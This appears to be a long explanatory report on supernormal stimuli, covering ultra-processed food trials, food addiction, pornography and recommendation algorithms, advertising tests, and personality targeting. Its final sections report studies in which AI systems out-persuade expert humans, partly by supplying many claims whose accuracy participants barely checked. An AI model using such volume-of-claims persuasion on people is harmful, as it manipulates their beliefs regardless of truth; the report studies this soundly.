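The NIH trial's two diets matched in energy density only when drinks were counted. The ultra-processed meals contained little fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the accompanying drinks. These drinks lowered the average calories per gram but probably did little to fill anyone up. Without them, the ultra-processed food had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed food.

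The participants also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by 17 kcal a minute. People whose eating speed differed more between the diets tended to show a larger difference in intake, though the correlation was moderate. Earlier research that Hall and colleagues cite suggests that a 20% change in eating speed can change intake by 10 to 13%. The ultra-processed diet also offered slightly less protein, and people might have eaten more to make up the shortfall. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

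Jeffrey Brunstrom of the University of Bristol and his colleagues later reanalyzed the data to see which parts of each meal people had chosen. Their paper, *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, complicates the idea of overeating, because people on the ultra-processed diet ate less food but more calories. According to HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026), the unprocessed meals people put together weighed 57% more than the ultra-processed ones, because people filled up on fruit and vegetables.

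Hall then designed a second trial to separate the effects of energy density from those of hyperpalatability. He told Bonnie Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action* about its four diets and the interim results from the first half of the participants.

| Diet | Energy density | Hyperpalatable foods | Calories eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | Baseline |
| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 a day more |
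| Ultra-processed | High | Few | More, though perhaps by a smaller amount |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overeating |

If these results hold up, ultra-processing by itself does not make people overeat. The last diet still contained dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, so those additives are probably not the main cause. High energy density seems to be enough to raise intake, and hyperpalatable foods may raise it further. But the trial did not test a diet with many hyperpalatable foods and low energy density, even though almost half of the hyperpalatable items in the US database had fewer than 2 kcal per gram. The trial therefore can't show how much the combinations of fat, sugar and salt matter on their own.

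*The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* tested texture more directly, in an 11-day trial comparing meals that people eat slowly with meals that they eat fast. Nearly all the meals were ultra-processed (89% of the slow ones and 97% of the fast ones). A large enough difference in texture reduced intake, and people did not compensate by eating more later. The paper recommends combining slower textures with lower energy density, since people take in the most when they eat energy-dense food quickly.

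Energy density and eating speed are therefore currently the best-supported explanations, and both work through how many calories a person swallows each minute. Some researchers think this leaves out what happens after swallowing, and Ludwig (2026) argues in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* for concentrating on food's metabolic effects. In *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, Dolan (2026) describes a trial that gives Ludwig some support. Adults had a substantially larger rise in insulin after an ultra-processed meal than after a meal with nearly identical nutrients. They also burned slightly more calories after the ultra-processed meal. But a larger rise in insulin after one meal does not show that people will eat more at the next.

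### Did companies do this on purpose?

Companies try to make food that people enjoy and buy again. It is harder to show what they knew about overeating, partly because they keep their recipes and test results private. Fazzino and colleagues noted that popular books and documentaries had widely publicized the industry's formulas, but the numbers remained "virtually unknown to the scientific community", so the researchers had to work backwards from finished foods.

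Much of the suspicion comes from the tobacco industry's history in food. *Binge Eating Disorder Is a Social Justice Issue* names R. J. Reynolds as an owner of Hawaiian Punch and Philip Morris as an owner of Kool-Aid, Capri Sun, Tang, General Foods and Kraft. According to *The battle over “food addiction”*, Fazzino's 2023 study of food brands that tobacco companies had owned showed that these companies bought food firms between 1965 and 2002 and added sugar to particular products to make them hyperpalatable and sell more.

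This summary doesn't fit well with Fazzino's own definition. Extra sugar makes a food hyperpalatable only if more than a fifth of its calories also come from fat, and the definition excludes drinks such as Kool-Aid. Even a perfect comparison of recipes wouldn't show whether tobacco companies changed the recipes or bought already hyperpalatable brands because they sold well. To find out, one would need each product's recipe from before and after the purchase.

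Proving that companies intended to addict customers would take even stronger evidence, such as a memo that treats customers' loss of control as a goal. *The battle over “food addiction”* argues by analogy with cigarette makers, who manipulated nicotine levels to keep people smoking. It also mentions sodas from Los Angeles shops in which up to 65% of the sugar was fructose, rather than the half usually assumed, and asks whether manufacturers did this deliberately. A chemical analysis can't answer that. The city of San Francisco filed a lawsuit in December 2025 that Ludwig quotes as accusing food companies of acting "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts", but this is so far only an allegation.

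A company could also cause compulsive eating without intending to. If it keeps whichever recipes sell best, and some of its best customers are people who cannot stop eating, its recipes will gradually change in ways that keep those people buying. Nobody at the company has to know this is happening, just as a cuckoo chick doesn't have to know why its begging works. Knowing a company's intent therefore helps much more in judging how much to blame it than in predicting what it will sell.

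Exploitation is only part of the explanation. Hall told Liebman that American farm policy, out of fear of famine, encouraged a huge surplus. The four main US crops now supply about 15,000 kcal per person per day. Most of this goes to exports, fuel and animal feed, but some becomes cheap ingredients for ultra-processed food. In Hall's first trial, the ingredients for the ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, against $151 for the unprocessed ones. Manufacturers also have reason to remove water from food, since dry food is lighter to transport and keeps longer, but this makes the food more energy-dense. Energy density, the property with the best evidence for causing overeating, may therefore be partly a by-product of making food cheap and durable, which is closer to the novelty hypothesis. Combinations of fat, sugar and salt are more likely to have been tuned deliberately, but researchers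 know less about how much extra eating they cause.

### Can food be addictive?

Some people say they are addicted to certain foods, and psychologists have tried to measure whether they are. The usual tool is the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that Ashley Gearhardt and her colleagues adapted from the criteria for drug addiction. Its questions cover, for example, whether people eat more than they meant to, fail when they try to cut down, or feel unwell when they stop eating certain foods. People who report enough symptoms, along with distress or impairment, meet the scale's definition of food addiction. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that estimates the rate at 14% among adults outside clinics.

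Gearhardt's case also depends on what the foods are like. *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra-Processed Food Policy*, which she co-wrote, compares them to cigarettes. The products differ, but companies can optimize both for repeated use while telling customers that consumption is a personal responsibility. Gearhardt discloses that she has advised law firms and non-profit organizations on ultra-processed food, sometimes for pay. *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction*, a review of the research, similarly stresses that these foods do not exist in nature and that manufacturers deliberately made them hyperpalatable.

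Critics object that nobody has found an addictive ingredient in food that plays the role of nicotine. Few people binge on fruit, even though it contains sugar, the obvious candidate. Supporters can answer that the combination of fat and sugar matters, since natural foods rarely contain a lot of both. They can also point to gambling disorder, which psychiatrists recognize although it involves no substance. But if an addiction needs no substance, the problem might be addictive eating rather than addictive food, which would weaken the comparison with cigarettes.

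Another objection is that the category of ultra-processed food is too broad. Louie, who criticizes the feeding trials, notes that the category includes fortified plant milks and wholegrain bread with emulsifiers as well as soft drinks and sweets. A claim that all of these are addictive would be hard to believe. Supporters could narrow the claim to foods that combine fat with refined carbohydrate, but they would then need evidence about those foods, and most surveys and trials cover the whole category.

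The questionnaire has problems too. A smoker can give up cigarettes completely, but everyone has to eat, and somebody on a strict diet may report cravings and failed attempts to cut down because the diet makes them hungry. Food addiction also often occurs together with binge eating disorder, an established diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the newer label adds. However, the questionnaire does require distress or impairment, which a person who merely likes biscuits would not report.

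A popular claim is that ultra-processed food releases dopamine in the brain on a scale similar to addictive drugs. Darcey and colleagues tested this in 50 healthy adults, using a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine released in the brain displaces some of the tracer, and a scanner detects the drop. Each participant had one scan after an overnight fast and another that began 30 minutes after they started drinking a 418-kcal vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar.

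Average binding did not change, and people's responses were unrelated to their body fat. Stimulant drugs typically reduce binding by 10 to 20% on the same kind of scan. The result is good evidence against the popular claim, at least for the period after a drink reaches the stomach. Earlier studies had found a response, including a small study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*. Darcey and colleagues suspect that the responses found in very small groups were false positives.

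But the scan cannot rule out that food is addictive. Nicotine is addictive, yet it reduces binding by only about 5%, and some studies detect no effect. Repeated scans of the same person can differ by about 6%, so an effect that small is easy to miss. Individual differences may also matter. People whose dopamine seemed to rise rated the milkshake as more pleasant and wanted more of it, and those with larger responses tended to eat more chocolate chip cookies at a later buffet. These comparisons were exploratory, and some of the results may be due to chance.

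The study also excluded people with a history of addiction or disordered eating, and few of its participants reported symptoms of food addiction, so it tested the milkshake on the people least likely to have it. The feeding trials are similarly limited because UPDATE excluded people with eating disorders. They show that ordinary adults consume more calories on some diets than on others, which can happen without loss of control. Finding out whether a minority of people respond to particular foods as others do to nicotine will require studies of that minority.

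## Pornography and the sexual drive

Pornography gives viewers the visual signs of a partner without a partner, whereas even the least nourishing snack contains some calories. In the terms of Goodhart's law, it is a causal failure, like the sweetness of sucralose. Studios can also exaggerate those signs by casting performers with unusual bodies and filming them flatteringly. Viewers can switch from one performer to another within seconds, which no ancestral environment allowed.

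Whether pornography is supernormal in the strict sense is less clear, because people would have to respond to it more strongly than to a real partner. Laboratory studies usually compare one picture or film with another. They can show which images arouse people most and how people respond to seeing the same images repeatedly. Tinbergen's team could imitate the natural stimulus with a cardboard gull, but these studies include no equivalent for a real partner.

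Men use pornography more than women do. *The Pornography “Rebooting” Experience* cites a representative American survey in which 47% of men and 16% of women used it at least monthly. The difference may not come from how strongly the brain reacts to sexual images. An early study of 28 people found that the amygdala, a region that responds to such images, reacted differently in men and women, but *Neural substrates of sexual arousal are not sex dependent* pooled data from 1,850 people and did not confirm this.

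### Boredom and new material

People respond less to sexual images they have already seen. In a typical experiment, researchers repeatedly show participants the same erotic material, measure blood flow in the genitals and ask how aroused they feel. According to *Auditory Cues Alter the Magnitude and Valence of Subjective Sexual Arousal*, arousal falls in both women and men, a decline psychologists call habituation, and recovers when the researchers unexpectedly change the material or its context. Tiredness alone therefore does not explain the decline.

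Many male mammals respond similarly to new partners. A male rat that has mated to exhaustion with one female will start again when a new one arrives. Biologists call this the Coolidge effect, after a joke about US president Calvin Coolidge, and *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* also lists voles, cats, sheep and hamsters. Exhausted laboratory rats ejaculate no semen when they mate again, which counts against the obvious explanation that males move on to new females to father more young. They do dislodge the plug that an earlier male left in the female's genital tract, along with some of his sperm, so the behaviour may have evolved to reduce a rival's chances of fathering young.

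The effect is also not universal. In *No effect of mate novelty on sexual motivation in the freshwater snail*, researchers gave snails either the same partner or a new one in three successive trials, and novelty made no difference. *Sex-specific responses to sexual familiarity, and the role of olfaction in Drosophila* reports that male fruit flies prefer to court new females, but females weakly prefer males they already know.

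Applying the animal findings on sexual novelty to people requires some caution. Male hamsters lose their preference for new females when experimenters disrupt their sense of smell, and videos carry no scent. The animal experiments test whether an exhausted male mates again, while the human ones measure arousal at pictures. Women's arousal also recovers with new material, which a theory about males fathering more young does not explain. A general tendency to tire of anything repeated, as people do with food, might be enough to explain the human results.

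*The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* directly tested whether pornography makes men prefer new women. In its first experiment, heterosexual men watched slideshows and rated the attractiveness of women's faces and bodies, some of which they had seen before. The researchers preregistered the prediction that nude pictures of popular pornographic actresses would make familiar bodies less appealing. Familiar bodies did lose some appeal on second viewing, though familiar faces did not, but this happened whatever the slideshow contained. When the slideshows were analyzed separately, the nude version seemed to have the predicted effect and the clothed version did not, but a direct comparison showed no difference between them. The paper's full title states its overall conclusion, that sexual arousal makes familiar women less salient to men judging attractiveness. That would be a much weaker effect than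 the one in rats.

There is therefore good evidence that people lose interest in familiar material and that their interest returns with new material. Whatever the evolutionary reason for this response, free video sites supply practically unlimited new material.

### How video sites choose what people see

Adler (2024), in *Arousal by Algorithm*, dates the industry's transformation to 2007, when free streaming sites modelled on YouTube began to displace shops, mail order and pay-per-view. Aylo, called MindGeek until 2023, owns Pornhub and many of its competitors. The company's sites received 4.5 billion visits a month in 2020. They earn most of their money from advertising and data, so a video that brings people back is valuable even if nobody pays to watch it.

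Studios use data from viewers to decide what to film. *My Stepdad's Huge Dataset* (Turner, 2018) describes a production company that took a story from a paying customer's suggestion on its online forum and gave the director instructions for filming it. Paying customers are rare. The finance chief of one studio guessed that there might be one for every 10,000 viewers. At that rate, a million viewers would include about a hundred customers, and a fantasy that thirty of them share could be worth filming even if it doesn't appeal to the other viewers. How much pornography of a certain kind is made is therefore a poor guide to what most viewers want.

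The videos visitors see first depend heavily on popularity. Rama, Bainotti and colleagues (2022), in *The platformization of gender and sexual identities*, loaded Pornhub's homepage 600 times over two hours without logging in. The 27,508 listings they recorded included only 122 different videos. Popular videos get prominent places, where more clicks tend to make them more popular still. The team also created ten accounts with different declared gender identities and recorded their homepages for a week. Most sections showed every account the same videos, but the personal recommendations varied with the declared gender.

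Pornhub does not publish its formula. Rama and colleagues infer that it probably rewards videos that make people return, since few people watch pornography for long at a time. A site could also try several thumbnails, the still pictures that represent each video, and keep the one that gets the most clicks. Raustiala and Sprigman (2018), in *Mindgeek, or the Biggest Digital Streaming Platform You've Never Heard Of*, called MindGeek "a master at gathering and using data to structure and produce content", so it would have had the means to do this, but that does not show that it tuned any particular picture.

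Adler goes further and argues that these systems change what people want, leading them towards extremes, as critics say YouTube and Facebook do with politics. *Very large, largely silent* (Rigotti, Döring and Rossoni, 2026) analysed the risk reports that three pornography companies submitted to the European Commission in 2025. One of the companies, XVideos, wrote that algorithmic ranking could gradually expose users to more extreme material. However, EU law requires such companies to list foreseeable risks, and XVideos had not measured whether this was happening.

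Stripchat considered the risks from its recommendations unlikely to occur, partly because its system only suggests similar content already on the site. This is not very reassuring, because a series of similar videos can still lead a viewer to very different content. Aylo claimed that Pornhub's safeguards are better than social media's but gave no evidence, though it does let users turn recommendations off. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission's preliminary findings rejected one-click age checks and criticized pornography sites for focusing on business concerns, such as their reputation, when they assessed risks.

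Some users describe drifting towards more extreme material. In *Clarifying and extending our understanding of problematic pornography use*, a 25-year-old man reports having watched "things that I would have once found disgusting". Habituation could cause this without any recommendations, because a bored viewer will search for something different. To separate the effects of habituation and recommendations, researchers would have to compare people who receive personal recommendations with similar people who do not. The audit of Pornhub cannot separate them, because its accounts differed in declared gender, not in viewing history.

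AI image and video generators make the search easier still. A viewer can describe a scene instead of looking for it, and the scene no longer needs enough paying customers to cover the cost of filming. Total viewing might not rise much, since free material was already practically unlimited, but people's choices could become narrower or stranger. Generators are also used to make deepfakes, which show real people in scenes they never took part in. XVideos included deepfakes in the only risk category it rated high. Erotic companion apps have the further attraction of replying to the user.

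### The dispute over addiction

ICD-11 includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, and heavy use of pornography is its most common form. According to *Evaluation and treatment of compulsive sexual behavior*, to be diagnosed, a person must repeatedly fail to control intense sexual impulses for six months or more, with significant distress or impairment. They may, for example, neglect their health or continue the behaviour despite getting little or no satisfaction from it. Continuing without satisfaction looks like wanting without liking.

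The American manual, DSM-5, has no such diagnosis. An earlier edition mentioned sexual addiction, but the next one dropped it for lack of data, according to *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines on the assessment*. A proposal to include "hypersexual disorder" in DSM-5 failed. *Sex differences in compulsive sexual behavior disorder* attributes this to insufficient evidence and to concern that people might misuse the diagnosis in legal cases.

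ICD-11 classes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder as an impulse control disorder, although it classes gambling and gaming disorder as addictive behaviours. The World Health Organization's working group on impulse control disorders had proposed the diagnosis. The classification implies that a patient cannot resist an urge, but not that the condition works like drug addiction, which researchers still dispute. The diagnosis replaced the previous edition's "excessive sexual drive", a category which, as *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* notes, referred to nymphomania and satyriasis but described no specific symptoms. The new criteria closely resemble those for gaming disorder, so the dispute over addiction is more about what causes the symptoms than about what the symptoms are.

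Brain scans have not settled whether pornography can be addictive. *Novelty, conditioning and attentional bias to sexual rewards* compared 22 men who had compulsive sexual behaviour with 40 volunteers. The men with compulsive behaviour had a stronger preference for new sexual images. Activity in their dorsal anterior cingulate cortex also fell faster as sexual images were repeated, while responses to money showed no such difference. People who believe in pornography addiction can compare this to drug tolerance, but sceptics can reply that these men simply get bored sooner, and that a scan at one point in time cannot show whether their boredom led to heavy viewing or resulted from it. One of the main comparisons was also barely significant (p = 0.049), so the finding needs repeating with more people.

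People can feel addicted to pornography without having the disorder. The psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues found that moral disapproval of pornography predicted whether people felt addicted better than the amount they used did. If two men each watch it once a month and only one believes it is a sin, that man is much more likely to call himself an addict. Grubbs calls this conflict between values and behaviour moral incongruence. *The Social Representations of Pornography Consumers Among Individuals in Romantic Relationships* summarizes his model, in which problems with pornography can arise from loss of control or from moral incongruence. A doctor using ICD-11 should not diagnose the disorder if a patient's distress comes entirely from moral disapproval.

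Moral conflict does not explain every case. In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation in Distress and Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, a survey of 1,620 Romanians, people who were more impulsive or had more trouble managing their emotions also tended to feel more addicted. Someone raised religiously can feel guilty about using pornography and also be unable to control it. But questionnaires mainly about guilt will identify different people from questionnaires about failed attempts to stop. Sheikhi, Mohammadkhani and Akbari (2026) suggest in *Psychological correlates of problematic pornography use* that this may be why the research is so inconsistent, and they sorted 111 samples by the type of questionnaire.

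Estimates of problematic pornography use vary. A survey in 42 countries put it at between 3.2% and 16.6%, according to *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation*. For compulsive sexual behaviour in general, *Two subtypes of compulsive sexual behavior disorder* gives about 2% to 9.6%, with higher rates in men. It also mentions a study of online sex addiction that used different measures for each sex and found a rate of 22.9% in women and 5% in men. Because a change of questionnaire can reverse the difference between the sexes, none of these percentages is very reliable. Most people who use pornography probably do so without significant harm.

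### Does pornography replace partners?

If pornography satisfied the sexual drive completely, people might stop looking for partners, but it might equally make them want a partner more. One 20-year-old man, among users describing their problems with pornography, said it left him unsatisfied because he was not with anyone. Others used it to relieve loneliness, so if single people report more viewing in a survey, the reason may only be that being single leads people to watch pornography.

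Longitudinal studies, which question the same people more than once, can show whether pornography use preceded a couple's separation, but that order does not prove that the viewing caused the separation. A couple might drift apart, for example, and one of them might start watching more pornography a year before they separate. The study would record the viewing first, although the failing relationship caused both. Moral disapproval also complicates the results, because the same amount of viewing might end one relationship and pass without comment in another.

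A fair comparison group is also hard to find. In Australia, 76% of men had used pornography within the past year, so men who never use it are unusual. Some of them abstain for religious reasons, and religious people tend to marry earlier and have more children anyway. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning regular viewers to give up pornography, but a few months of abstinence would reveal little about marriage.

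An effect on fertility would be harder still to establish. Couples with reliable contraception have sex many times for each child they conceive, so pornography could replace a lot of sex without preventing any births. To reduce births, it would have to stop people from forming couples or wanting children. Birth rates in Japan and much of Europe also fell below replacement level decades before free streaming sites existed. Pornography may still keep some people from finding partners, particularly those who cannot control their use, but evidence that some users are distressed does not show that this happens across a population.

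## Advertising from print coupons to automated online tests

Food companies and video sites publish little about their tests, but advertisers have described theirs for a century. In his manual *Scientific Advertising* (1923), the American copywriter Claude Hopkins explained how to find out which of several advertisements sells the most. Later methods are mostly faster and larger versions of those he described.

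### Coupons, towns and letters

Hopkins put a coupon in each advertisement, usually offering a sample or a booklet, with a key that identified the advertisement. For one five-dollar article, the cost per reply was 85 cents for one advertisement, $14.20 for another and 41 cents for a third. For another product, Hopkins had returns on nearly 2,000 headlines printed above almost identical text, and he writes that a new headline often multiplied replies by five or ten. Some advertisements attracted many people who never bought anything, so he based his final decisions on the cost per customer.

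Advertisements in different magazines are hard to compare because the magazines have different readers. Publishers later offered split runs, printing two versions of an advertisement in alternate copies of the same issue so that similar people saw each. Hopkins also compared whole towns. For one food company he tried more than fifty plans in five years, and the last cut the cost of selling by 75%. Letters were easier to test. One magazine publisher would try 25 letters on 1,000 people each before sending the best to five million.

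Hopkins thought human nature had hardly changed since Caesar, so a response discovered once could be used indefinitely. A brush company's salesmen gave each housewife a free brush, which made her anxious to return the favour. A set of books for businessmen sold badly until the seller offered to print the buyer's name in gilt on each volume. Hopkins attributed this to "some peculiar kink in human psychology". Both methods are exploitation in the sense of the first section, but exaggeration did not always do better in tests. The best mail-order advertisements were plain, with small type and long factual text. When one advertiser added a striking row of chickens to an incubator advertisement, the advertisement cost 50% more and brought no extra sales.

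These are a salesman's stories about his own trade, and nobody can check them now. But they show that advertisers were searching systematically and keeping records long before computers.

### Faster feedback

Radio and television gave advertisers worse feedback. Audiences can't clip coupons from a broadcast, and ratings estimate how many people tuned in to a programme, which is weak evidence of whether a commercial sold anything.

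The internet made the testing of advertisements much better. In an A/B test, a website randomly assigns visitors to the existing version of a page or an altered one and compares what they do. Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's experiments, and Thomke reported in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017) that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Booking.com each conducted more than 10,000 experiments a year.

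Their main example comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where in 2012 an employee suggested a different way to display ad headlines. It needed only a few days of programming, but managers had hundreds of other proposals and gave it low priority. More than six months later, an engineer tested it anyway. Within hours the new version was earning so much that it set off an automatic alert, which usually indicates a bug, but there was none. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the main measures of users' experience did not get worse. GoodUI's *6 Tests By Ronny Kohavi* lists the test under "Long Titles", which suggests that the new headlines were simply longer.

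The best money-making idea in Bing's history had looked unimportant to the people who ran it. Experts often misjudge ideas, and only about 10 to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing have positive results. Hopkins had similarly warned that an advertiser's judgement is often wrong nine times in ten. But the 12% gain was in Bing's revenue, and it does not show whether users found better products or advertisers sold more. A longer headline may inform people, or it may just draw clicks away from the ordinary search results.

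A badly chosen measure could have made Bing worse. If a search engine returns less relevant results, people search again and click on more advertisements, so searches and revenue both rise until users leave for a rival. Bing therefore chose to minimize the number of searches per task and maximize the number of tasks people brought to it. A company whose customers find it hard to leave has less reason to correct its measures in this way.

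An ordinary A/B test shows the worse version to half the visitors until it ends. A bandit algorithm, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, shifts traffic toward the better-performing version during the test. In one common method, each version's share of new visitors equals the probability, given the results so far, that it is the best. Suppose two headlines have had 1,000 views each, and one has 20 clicks and the other 30. The second has about a 92% chance of being better, so it gets about 92% of the next visitors. The first gets the rest, in case its lower count was due to chance.

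Language models have since made it faster to write the versions. Hopkins often spent hours on a single headline, whereas a model can write a thousand in minutes. In a conversation, it can also tailor every message to one person and adjust to each answer.

In the comparison below, the counts for coupons, towns, letters and A/B tests come from Hopkins and from Kohavi and Thomke. The other entries are rough estimates.

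| Method | Versions | Delay before feedback | Who gets a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons | Nearly 2,000 headlines for one product | Weeks | Readers of a publication |
| Town tests | Over 50 plans in five years | Weeks to months | A town |
| Letters | 25 before one mailing | Weeks | People on a mailing list |
| Broadcasting with ratings | A few commercials | Days to weeks | A programme's audience |
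| A/B tests | Over 10,000 tests a year at one company | Hours to weeks | Randomly chosen users |
| Bandit algorithms | Dozens or more at once | Minutes to hours | Each new visitor |
| AI-written messages | Practically unlimited | Seconds, in a conversation | One person |

### What a larger search can find

Testing more versions of an ad helps, but each improvement takes far more versions than the last. Suppose the quality of the versions follows a bell curve and the test always picks the best one. On average, the best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 1,000 versions to a million adds slightly less than going from 10 to 1,000.

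Test results are noisy, so the winner tends to be worse than it looks, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the publisher's 25 letters were equally good, each with a true reply rate of 2%, the average letter would get 20 replies from its 1,000 recipients, but the luckiest would get about 29. A publisher who then mailed that letter to five million people expecting 2.9% to reply would get replies from only about 2%.

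The loss is easy to calculate if the noise also follows a bell curve. Let *q* be the standard deviation of real quality and *e* that of the noise. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(*q*² + *e*²), and on average only a fraction *q*²/(*q*² + *e*²) of the winner's lead is real. The expected gain from a perfect test therefore shrinks by a factor of

*q* / √(*q*² + *e*²)

The table gives the winner's real advantage in standard deviations of quality. The last column assumes a fixed audience split equally among the versions. The audience is sized so that noise equals the real differences when there are 10 versions.

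| Versions | Perfect test | Noise equal to real differences | Noise three times as large | Fixed audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

When tests are very noisy, choosing the best of a million versions of an advertisement gives no better result than a perfect test of ten. With a fixed audience, adding versions eventually makes the result worse, because too few people see each one. Bandit algorithms reduce this problem by dropping poor versions early, but they still need data from viewers to identify them. Cheap AI-written advertisements should therefore help a company with a billion users much more than a shop with a thousand.

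Testing many ideas may find larger gains than a bell curve predicts. Most changes at Microsoft altered engagement by less than 1%, but opening Hotmail in a new browser tab raised clicks on the MSN home page by 8.9% in a test with about 900,000 British users. A later test with 2.7 million Americans gave similar results. If effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, an effect this large would practically never occur. Gains also accumulate, because a company can keep each successful change and test the next idea against it. Bing's revenue-related changes together raised revenue per search by 10 to 25% a year.

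### How much advertisements change what people buy

Advertisers ultimately want profit, which is much harder to measure than clicks. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments in which American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on online advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser often can't tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

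An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), shows why with a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales over the period are $7 per person, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. An experiment on 200,000 people would fail to detect the campaign's effect 74% of the time. Two million people would usually be enough to show that it had some effect, but distinguishing a 15% return from a 5% loss would typically take hundreds of millions of person-weeks.

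Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not is even less reliable, because advertisers choose whom to target. If showing an advertisement costs half a cent and a sale earns $30, the advertisement breaks even by persuading one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the targeted people were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than the others, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of a break-even advertisement by a factor of about 600.

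Lewis and Rao conclude that there is little "selective pressure" on how much firms advertise, and they found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts. This is a problem for the exploitation hypothesis, because a search for people's weak points needs usable feedback to succeed. Advertisers can test on clicks instead, but this selects whatever people click on, which benefits a platform that charges by the click even when the advertiser gains nothing.

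Average effects also seem to be small. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off* describes a study of 288 brands in which at least 11.2% had a significant positive long-term return. *Advertising*, an overview of marketing research, reports that in the best field studies, the effect of advertising was negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero for most brands. Sales are noisy, so many of the insignificant results could hide a modest benefit. Studies of single brands can also miss an effect on the whole market. If all soft drink makers advertise, people might drink more soda even though no brand gains much on its rivals.

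### The dispute over personality targeting

An advertisement with a small average effect might work much better on the right person. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this on Facebook in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. In one experiment, they used a single "like" to guess whether each person was introverted or extraverted, and ran a British beauty retailer's advertisements, each designed for one type or the other. According to the trade publication WARC, the researchers assessed more than 3.5 million people, and the advertisements led to over 10,000 clicks and 390 purchases. Matz and colleagues concluded that matching a message to a person's personality makes it more persuasive.

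Only 390 purchases came from millions of people. Chance could easily split that number 214 to 176 between two equally good sets of advertisements, a difference of 22%, so only a large effect on sales would be distinguishable from chance.

Critics made the more basic objection that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. Its software shows each advertisement to the users predicted to respond, so an advertisement for extraverts might do well because Facebook showed it to better customers. The researchers replied that this was extremely unlikely to explain a similar pattern across several studies with different methods, and they encouraged others to use Facebook's newer tools for A/B tests. But *The A-B Test Deception* argues that experiments run through advertising platforms can mislead in the same way, since the software may still deliver each version to a different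 mix of people. In *Psychological targeting*, Sharp, Danenberg and Bellman (2018) went further and argued that the original results refute the claim.

Studies of AI-written messages have produced mixed results on personality targeting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages that AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and a larger 2025 study that found only small effects. Personality targeting probably works to some degree, but the evidence does not support the idea that a few "likes" give advertisers control over people.

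### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

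The researchers tried to give the experts a good chance. The debaters chose which positions everyone would argue for, and the best persuaders in each expert group won up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
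| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI systems | A prompt telling them to provide information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Restricting the AI to roughly human length and speed made much more difference than the coaching, and it then only tied with the coached debaters.

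Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted, and groups of persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. Hopkins's mail-order advertisers had reached a similar conclusion, and their motto was "The more you tell the more you sell". Accuracy seemed to matter little, as participants could barely tell better than chance when a persuader's claims were false. The evidence about cause is incomplete because the restriction changed both length and speed, and the close relationship between claims and persuasion comes from the averages of only 13 groups.

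More claims might be more persuasive because each one adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that a particular person finds convincing, which would be the best-of-*n* effect inside a single conversation. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be close to a supernormal stimulus. A person who can produce 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes usually knows the subject well, but an AI can do it for almost any position. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

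In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The relative difference is large, but the stakes were very low.

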